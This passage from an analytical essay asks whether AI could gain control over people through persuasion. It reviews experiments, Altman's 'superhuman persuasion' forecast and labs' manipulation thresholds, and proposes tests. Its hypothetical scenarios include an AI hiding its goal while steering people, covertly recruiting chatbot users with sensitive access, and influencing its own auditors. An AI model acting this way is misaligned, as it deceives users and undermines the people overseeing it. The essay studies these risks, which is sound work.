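| Gave up part of a bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

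The first three rows include only people who initially leaned the other way. In finance, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did. But the effect on what people did with their own money was much smaller and was statistically significant only for the investment.

Telling the AI to manipulate made little difference outside the health task. In the policy conversations, the instruction raised the share of messages with manipulative tactics from 9% to 30% but didn't significantly increase any of the outcomes. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds, while those who received attacks on other groups were more likely to. These are correlations, and the AI may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

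The study comes closer to harmful persuasion than most, but neither fund was clearly the wrong choice, the supplements didn't exist, and people could lose only a small bonus. The results show that an AI can push people towards a goal it hides from them, but not how often it could persuade someone to do something that would ruin them or endanger others.

### From a susceptible person to a chosen one

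The reports and chat logs make it plausible that a chatbot can influence some people very strongly without anyone intending it. This matters for the claim that persuading a few people would be enough, because it weakens the assumption that everyone would end a conversation before it seriously harmed them.

But to gain power through persuasion, an AI would have to control whose beliefs change and in which direction. In the cases described here, the users selected themselves, and they ended up with very different beliefs, about religion, physics, love or their own importance. A chatbot that agrees with whatever people tell it can greatly change their beliefs without being able to choose what they end up believing. Someone who now believes he is a prophet may be no more willing than before to hand over his employer's passwords. To show that an AI could control the direction of such changes,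 researchers would have to choose the outcome in advance and compare several AIs that pursued different outcomes.

It is particularly hard to draw conclusions about the heads of AI companies from these cases. According to the essay, they would probably be unusually easy to persuade, because they tend to believe that AI will turn out well and to think highly of what they have built. That might make them trust an AI's advice, but it wouldn't by itself make them follow it over the objections of their staff, investors and governments. There are also too few of them for a low success rate to be enough.

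However, if an AI could steer even one person in 1,000, a popular chatbot would give it a way to find the ones with useful jobs. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a job with valuable access, and these people are as easy to steer as anyone else. Among 800 million users, about 800 would have such a job and be steerable. The AI wouldn't need to pick them in advance, because it could learn during ordinary conversations who trusted it and where they worked. But if the company that runs the chatbot were watching for this pattern, 800 attempts to recruit people with sensitive jobs would be much harder to hide than one.

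## Whether persuasion arrived before general intelligence

An AI might be able to recruit people through ordinary conversations without being very good at anything else. If so, AI could become dangerously persuasive while still worse than people at most kinds of work. The ordering claim predicts something like this. Its best-known version is Sam Altman's post on X of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Altman expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and added that this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

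### What Altman predicted

Altman's 2023 post predicts that superhuman persuasion will come before superhuman general intelligence, but gives no dates. It would be correct if the first came in 2030 and the second in 2045, but not if both came in the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) paraphrases the prediction as persuasion long before "general intelligence". That version is harder to fulfil, because AI may match people's general intelligence before surpassing it.

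Altman didn't define "superhuman" or explain which strange outcomes he had in mind. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, collected reactions that show why the definition matters. One commentator said the fear was unfounded so far, since ChatGPT still made up books and articles. Another said some AI had already reached the point Altman warned about, because it could convince people of wrong conclusions. He admitted that human experts do this too, so his standard didn't require superhuman ability.

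Forecasts about which abilities AI will gain first have often been wrong, including Altman's. A week before Altman's post, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) quoted the remark that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought.

Altman later described a danger that needs no superhuman skill. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that most AI thinkers worry about bad people misusing AI or about AI deliberately taking over. He found it scarier that models might "accidentally take over the world", because a model that everyone talks to, and that keeps learning from them, could subtly convince them of something nobody intended. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

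Cowen's experience is only a partial answer, because a professor teaches a few hundred students who also hear from other professors. Altman said about a tenth of the world used ChatGPT each week, but he gave no example of a model changing people's minds by accident. His worry is about how many people a model reaches, so it isn't evidence about whether superhuman skill at persuasion arrives before general intelligence.

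### An order that is partly true by definition

A superintelligence would outperform people at nearly every kind of task, presumably including persuasion. If so, superhuman persuasion can't arrive later than superintelligence.

Chance alone could also produce a long gap. Suppose general intelligence consists of 20 abilities, and AI becomes superhuman at each of them at a random time within a 20-year period. On average, persuasion will arrive after 10 years and the last of the 20 abilities after about 19. That nine-year gap surely counts as "well before", although nothing about persuasion made it come early. To find out whether persuasion comes unusually early, we have to compare it with other individual abilities, such as mathematics and programming.

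### Why persuasion might come early

Language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it to persuade somebody. In the personal blog post *Super Persuasion by 4th Quarter 2027*, Twyman argues that models have absorbed billions of conversations, along with rhetoric textbooks and negotiation transcripts. He expects them to find patterns in our biases that no human could spot in real time. This is plausible for style and arguments. But the training text also includes failed attempts at persuasion, such as sales letters that sold nothing. A transcript seldom records whether anybody changed their mind, and it never shows what they would have thought without the conversation.

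Developers also train models on human approval. People compare two replies and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this program scores highly. People can only reward what seems right to them, so a model may learn to sound convincing faster than it learns to be correct. But a reply can also win approval by agreeing with the reader, so this training sometimes teaches a model to agree with people rather than persuade them.

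Persuasion by text also doesn't require a body. Clark describes an interview about AI that could run its own mines, factories and robots without human labour. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks this could happen within ten years, while the journalist interviewed with her gives a median estimate of 50 years. If general intelligence includes such physical work, persuasion could arrive long before it. But writing mathematical proofs and computer programs doesn't require a body either, so this is no reason to expect persuasion before mathematics.

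### Why it might come late

If the evolutionary argument discussed earlier is right, AI has less room to surpass us in persuasion than in mathematics, because our ancestors depended on persuading each other. The difficulty of getting feedback on persuasion may be a bigger obstacle.

When a model practises programming, a computer can run its code and check within seconds whether it works. Developers call this training on verifiable rewards. According to Forethought, long chains of reasoning trained this way have probably sped up AI progress in general. Clark reports a similar pattern at Recursive, a start-up whose automated research system set records in training small language models and in speeding up code for AI chips. The company says such results are most likely when a goal is well defined and can be measured quickly and repeatedly.

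Persuasion is slow to evaluate. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model moves opinions by one point more than the old one, and final ratings have a standard deviation of 25. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, each model needs about

2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1² = 9,800 conversations

One comparison costs about £55,000 if each volunteer takes 14 minutes and is paid £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid. It would still cost about £20,000 if adjusting for people's first ratings reduced the standard deviation to 15. The developer would then know only what people said straight after the chat, and would have to wait ten months to learn whether they were still persuaded by then.

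Some kinds of persuasion do have fast feedback. An analyst quoted by Lee points out that digital advertisers already find out which content works, and how often and when to show it. If persuasive skill depends on practice, AI should become good at winning clicks and small purchases long before it becomes good at changing people's loyalties.

### Persuasion beside other abilities

The results of 2025 and 2026 fit the argument about feedback fairly well. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team. Models were further behind in research. In October, Altman told Cowen that GPT-5 had shown a glimmer of new science, in "very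 tiny things".

The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders in text began that same month, and the paper came out in June 2026. Also in June, Against Moloch's newsletter *AI Radar #31* listed reports of AI near or sometimes above the level of human experts in coding, cybersecurity, mathematics and persuasion. By then, Recursive's system could propose a software research idea, program it, test it, choose the next one and repeat the cycle. But Clark thought AI still lacked the creativity to advance its own field in large steps. Persuasion in text therefore seems to have arrived at about the same time as several technical abilities, after AI had won programming contests and before it could match people at everything.

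These dates can mislead because a study comes out some time after the ability it measures first appears. The persuasion experiments began eight months before the paper came out, and one of the models was ChatGPT-4o. In the earlier British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had already moved opinions further than the elite debaters did before coaching. The issues were different, so this doesn't prove that the model would have beaten the debaters. But AI may well have been able to out-persuade experts in text a year or more before anyone published the result. It probably didn't have that ability much earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a debating system that failed to match professional debaters' rhetorical performance, although that system was very different from a modern chatbot.

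Results for a new model are usually published sooner for mathematics and programming than for persuasion. A developer can test the model on old contest problems the day it is ready, while a persuasion experiment takes months to recruit for, run and write up. Publication dates therefore make persuasive ability seem to have arrived later than it did. Linch thinks we understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, so it is hard to say how large this distortion is.

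### Scoring the forecast

| Meaning of "superhuman persuasion" | Has anyone shown it? | Altman's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts in typed conversations | Yes, in a paper of June 2026 | Right about the order, unless superhuman general intelligence has already arrived |
| AI beats the best humans in any setting | No | Undecided |
| AI can get almost anyone to do almost anything | No | Undecided |

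Even on the easiest definition, nobody can yet say whether superhuman persuasion came "well before" superhuman general intelligence, because we don't know when the latter will arrive. If general intelligence reached that level at the end of 2028, persuasion would have come two and a half years earlier, counting from the paper, or nearly four years earlier, counting from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

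No one has tested AI against leading politicians, salespeople or negotiators, or against expert persuaders face to face. AI might already beat them, but if Linch is right that it is still worse than the median professional at persuasion in the broad sense, it is far from doing so.

Even people who expect AI to control people through persuasion are still only predicting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026), Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including him, meaning overwhelm them in a single attempt. He offered no evidence that such systems exist. One reader of *My brush with superhuman persuasion* thinks AI will obviously become vastly superhuman at persuasion, because it could discover everyone's secrets and desires and use them for blackmail or bribes.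 But blackmail is coercion and bribery is payment, so success at either wouldn't make AI superhuman at persuasion.

The Decoder said in December 2025 that the year had proved Altman right. Its main evidence was harm to vulnerable people deeply attached to chatbots, including deaths that led to lawsuits. These may be the kind of strange outcomes he meant. But the cases include no comparison with human persuaders, and the article itself attributes the danger to chatbots' constant availability and social presence, which are different from superhuman skill.

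### No agreed test of general intelligence

Altman's own statements show how hard it is to date the arrival of general intelligence, the other half of his forecast. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that he considered OpenAI's newest model already smarter than he was. In the same interview, he looked ahead to 2030 for models that could do things people can't. In February 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026), he said early versions of "true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. One could argue from the remark about the newest model, taken literally, that general intelligence came first and the forecast failed, or from the February statement that persuasion is ahead.

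OpenAI has since suggested a common measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes a post of 30 November by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which treats superintelligence as something nobody has built yet. They propose limits on how far it may exceed people, and favour measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is

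(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 4

A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Researchers can use perplexity to rank models, but a score of 4 doesn't show whether a model is better than people at science, law or running a company. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be.

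### Why the order matters

The results of 2025 and 2026 don't support the idea that superhuman persuasion reliably comes before other dangerous abilities. AI was already near expert level in coding and cybersecurity by the time the persuasion paper appeared, so anyone who had waited for persuasion as a warning sign would have been warned late. We therefore can't assume that if AI can't out-persuade experts, it is also some way from being able to break into well-defended computer systems, for example.

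Persuasion could still be a danger before AI surpasses people in general intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI with misaligned objectives could influence the people who audit it. A company that waited for superhuman general intelligence before protecting its auditors might act years too late. Measures of general progress could also miss a rise in persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o, for example, differed in persuasiveness although they were probably equal in scale.

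The order matters most for the control claim. If a system could gain control over people before it surpassed them in general intelligence, researchers might see early signs of the ability in models they could still understand and switch off. If only a superintelligence could do it, experiments on weaker models might never show the ability, and companies would have to decide on precautions before anyone had seen it.

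## Thresholds in use and tests that both sides could accept

A company that wants to take precautions before a dangerous ability appears has to decide what level of ability would trigger them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union have written definitions of dangerous persuasion for this purpose. None of the definitions includes a number, so two people could read the same experimental result and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

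### OpenAI's levels and their removal

In its 2023 plan, OpenAI rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could reproduce at almost no cost. A "Low" model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article. A "Medium" one matched typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "High" model matched "a country-wide change agent", and a "Critical" one could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards, and would stop developing one that was still Critical with them. The company called its estimates of these levels speculative.

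In practice, the step from Medium to High mattered more than the step to Critical because it determined whether OpenAI could release a model. OpenAI didn't explain who counts as a country-wide change agent or how to compare a model with one. An AI that beats professional canvassers in typed conversations is clearly more persuasive than a random person, but no one knows whether it matches the leader of a national movement. A company eager to release the model could easily argue that it doesn't.

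OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in April 2025. Its recent models had already reached Medium by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, it must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It now addresses persuasion through rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

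Zvi objects that OpenAI doesn't even include persuasion among the risks it studies without formally tracking. Given the effects measured so far, removing the category is defensible, because it is hard to see how a ten-point shift that mostly fades within a year could lead to thousands of deaths. But an AI that could get almost anyone to do almost anything would easily meet the definition of severe harm, so the removal makes sense only if that ability is very unlikely or other tests would reveal it. OpenAI did keep some related abilities on its research list, including deceiving the people who oversee a model and tricking people into helping with a cyberattack.

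In 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, brought persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation". The term covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, and it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can catch a propagandist who runs a hundred accounts, but it won't show how much more persuasive a new model is than the last one, and it starts only after the public has access to the model.

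### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union

Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and kept it in the current version (2026). A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm that wouldn't have happened without generative AI. Because the threshold depends on harm, a model could cross it without being better than human experts or able to persuade everyone. But the company doesn't define "substantially", and it calls this level exploratory too.

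Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes new, earlier warning levels for harm that is significant but not yet severe. Google DeepMind created one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and one for models that might evade oversight, but none for manipulation. It also recommends against very costly measures to stop thieves from copying a manipulative model, because it expects the harm to come more slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This reasoning is plausible for propaganda but less convincing for a model that talks a few people with access to dangerous systems into misusing that access.

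Google DeepMind bases its manipulation tests on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, concludes that a model's success at manipulation in one area doesn't predict its success in another, so a developer can't assume that a test result on investments holds for health. Google DeepMind has published the materials, so outsiders can repeat the tests on other companies' models.

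According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the thresholds in the company's own safety policy cover weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not persuasion. The company does assess harmful manipulation in a separate compliance framework written for regulators. OpenAI divides its documents in the same way, so both companies seem to still assess manipulation because of the law.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must consider. The code defines it as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Because the definition includes decision-makers, it covers the sufficiency claim, and an AI that could win over only a few ministers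 would still count. But signatories set their own measurable thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), so two companies could choose very different ones.

### Why a percentile for arguments can mislead

OpenAI once quantified persuasion in the r/changemyview test that Linch compares with the secret Reddit trial. Contractors rated arguments from a model and from humans, and the model's score was the percentile its arguments reached among the human ones. The 95th percentile reportedly counted as superhuman, although by definition one in twenty human arguments reaches that level.

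Contractors' ratings are a poor measure of whether a reply changes someone's mind because the contractors don't hold the opinion in question. If Maria posts that zoos should close, a contractor with no view on zoos may admire a tidy essay about conservation whose argument Maria has already read ten times. A clumsy reply from a zookeeper might get a low rating and still change Maria's mind.

If rated quality and true effect both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ, an argument z standard deviations above average in quality will, on average, be ρ × z standard deviations above average in effect. The 95th percentile of rated quality is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the expected effect is 0.3 × 1.64 = 0.49 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 69th percentile. An argument that looks superhuman to the contractors would then be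 only moderately better than average at persuading people like Maria.

A percentile also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If every human argument moves readers by two to three points, a model that moves them by 3.1 points gets the same score as a model that could persuade anyone of anything, because both rank above all the human arguments.

### Predictions to write down in advance

The dispute over hypnosis lasted a century partly because each side could explain away any result. People who disagree about AI can avoid this by writing down what they expect before anyone runs the test. The table lists the results each view implies, though nobody has yet committed to them.

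| Question | If control is possible | If persuasion has a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Do more able models persuade more at human speed? | Yes, and the gains continue | Hardly at all |
| Does the effect survive a warning and a day's delay? | Mostly | Mostly not, if the message is false or harmful |
| Do people accept costly acts against their interests? | Acceptance falls slowly as the cost rises | Acceptance soon falls to almost nothing |
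| Do repeated conversations add up? | 20 do far more than 5 | 20 do little more than 5 |
| Can an AI move a person named in advance? | Nearly always | Only sometimes |

Researchers can test whether ability matters at equal throughput by taking models that range from weak to strong on tests of general ability and limiting them all to human message lengths and typing speeds. The constrained AI that tied with coached debaters shows that this is feasible. If stronger models still persuade more, they are using their words better, which is an assumption that people who expect control rely on.

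To test the effect of a warning, researchers can tell a random half of the volunteers that an AI will try to persuade them and may mislead them. Everyone gives a final rating the next day, after a chance to look things up or ask a friend. Half of the control group needs the same warning, since the warning might change ratings by itself. The election experiments already showed that an AI can change the views of people who know what it is trying to do, so the test should measure how much of the effect disappears. Sceptics should expect more of it to disappear when the AI argues for something false. If the effect of false claims persists after the warning and the delay as well as that of true claims, this would count against Mercier's view that people filter out bad messages.

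A test of costly acts needs a choice that is plainly bad for the person who makes it. Volunteers could earn £50 for an afternoon's work, and an AI could then try to talk them into swapping the money for a gift card worth £40, £25 or £5. Other volunteers would get the same offer from a professional salesperson, and a control group would get it after a neutral chat. If half of the volunteers accepted the £40 card and almost nobody accepted the £5 one, the result would favour the sceptics. If acceptance barely fell as the card's value dropped, it would be the best evidence so far for the control claim. The comparison with salespeople would also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained humans at this.

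Repeated contact calls for an AI that remembers its earlier conversations and keeps arguing for the same position, unlike the AIs in the weeks-long trials. Researchers would assign people at random to 1, 5 or 20 conversations over a month. If each conversation adds g points and a share f of the total fades before the next one, the gain after n conversations is

(g / f) × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)

If each conversation adds 2 points and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next, people are up 3.9 points after 5 conversations and 4.0 after 20. If nothing fades, they are up 10 and 40 points. The two views differ much more after 20 conversations than after 5, so shorter studies won't separate them well. The analysis has to include people who stop replying, because those who continue will tend to be the ones the AI is persuading. At the end of the month, the AI could also give everyone a piece of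 bad but harmless advice, to check whether trust has built up even if opinions have levelled off.

To test whether an AI can move a chosen person, which an average can't show, researchers could draw 100 names at random from a register of volunteers. They would toss a coin for each person to decide which of two charities the AI must get them to support. Without the coin toss, the AI could get credit for choices people would have made anyway. An AI with no influence would succeed about 50 times, and one that could control people should succeed at least 90 times. The researchers could then repeat the test with the same people and new pairs of charities. If the same people hold out every time, they are hard to move, but if the holdouts change, an AI that can keep trying may eventually reach nearly everyone.

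### A worked design

To test whether more able models are more persuasive at human speed, researchers could choose ten models from two years ago and ten current ones that score much higher on general ability. They would give all twenty the same instructions and hold them to about 50 words per message and 90 seconds per reply. Each volunteer would talk to one model, and the researchers would compare average final ratings for the two generations.

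They first have to decide how small a difference is worth detecting. Two percentage points is a reasonable choice. It is twice what the debaters gained from eight hours of coaching and about a fifth of their total effect, so a lead much smaller than that would hardly matter.

Suppose also that final ratings have a standard deviation of 17 points after adjusting for first ratings. With 1,000 conversations per group, this would give an interval of 1.5 points either way, about as wide as the intervals that Hackenburg and colleagues reported for human groups of roughly that size. For a 90% chance of detecting a true lead of 2 points at the usual 5% threshold, each generation needs about

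2 × 17² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 2² ≈ 1,520 conversations

Another 500 people would have a neutral chat, to check that both generations persuade at all. That makes 3,540 participants. If each session takes 20 minutes and pays £12 an hour, paying them would cost about £14,000, which a university could afford.

But the calculation treats each generation as if it were a single model. Models of similar ability can differ in persuasiveness for other reasons, as the two versions of GPT-4o did. If they vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the lead is

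√(17² × 2/1520 + 1² × 2/10) ≈ 0.76

The interval then extends about 1.5 points either way, and the chance of detecting a 2-point lead drops from 90% to about 75%. Doubling the number of volunteers would raise the chance to about 89%. But even with unlimited volunteers, the standard error couldn't fall below about 0.45 points, because ten models are a small sample of each generation. The EU code mentions large samples and statistical power as signs of a sound test, but a developer could meet both standards with thousands of volunteers and two models and still learn little about ability.

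The researchers would register these rules before they start:

- If the current models lead by less than 0.5 points, the whole interval lies below 2. This counts against the view that persuasion keeps improving with ability.
- If they lead by more than 1.5 points, the whole interval lies above zero. This counts against the view that models have reached a ceiling for a given number of words.
- If the lead is between 0.5 and 1.5 points, the interval contains both 0 and 2, and neither side has lost.

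The experiment will show a lead of more than 1.5 points about 75% of the time if the true lead is 2 points, but only about 2.5% of the time if there is no lead. Such a result is therefore 30 times as likely if the true lead is 2 points. A sceptic who initially gave a 2-point lead a 10% chance and no lead a 90% chance should, after seeing this result, raise the 10% to about 77%.

This would still be far from evidence of control. At 2 points every two years, models that now move people by 10 points would take 40 years to move them by 50. A very small lead wouldn't refute the control claim either, because a superintelligence might use methods that none of the twenty models could find. But people who expect control could then no longer cite a rising trend and would need a separate reason to expect a sudden jump.

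### What ethics rules out

No responsible researcher would let an AI try to take a volunteer's savings, get them to commit a crime, cut them off from their friends or make them delusional. These are the acts the control claim is about. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically when it concerns deeply held personal beliefs. Researchers therefore have to use harmless substitutes, and each leaves out something important.

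Results from small stakes may not carry over to large ones. Someone who gives away 50p of a bonus hasn't shown that they would give away £5,000. Researchers can raise the stake in steps and see how quickly people stop agreeing, but the largest stake they test will still be far smaller than anybody's life savings.

A test can use larger sums if the choice is reversible. A volunteer could sign over £500 of prize money, and the researchers could cancel the transfer the next day. But people agree more readily when they suspect that the researchers will protect them, as the students in Sydney did when they reached for the snake. Success in such a test could therefore reflect trust in the university rather than the AI's skill.

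Advance consent solves part of the problem with secret trials like the one on Reddit. People could agree in January to let an AI try to deceive them at some point that year, without knowing when or how. By June, most will have stopped expecting it. However, those who sign up are probably more curious and trusting than those who refuse, and those who remember the agreement will be more suspicious than an ordinary fraud victim.

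Researchers also have a duty to tell participants afterwards about any falsehoods they heard, which makes lasting effects hard to study. If an AI persuades someone of a false claim on Monday and the researchers correct it on Tuesday, nobody can find out whether the person would still have believed it in December. Long follow-ups are easier to justify when the AI has told the truth, but people worry least about that case.

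The password test can be made fairly harmless. Each volunteer gets a secret word and £50, which they keep only if they haven't revealed the word after a month. They know that an AI will try to get it out of them, they have to read every message, and they may ask anyone for advice. This version keeps the named target, the warning, the repeated contact and a real cost. But volunteers don't have to betray an employer or risk their jobs, so an AI that got the word from 90 people in 100 might still fail to get a bank's passwords from its employees. A failure would be easier to interpret, because an AI that couldn't talk most people out of £50 would be very unlikely to talk almost anyone into ruining themselves.
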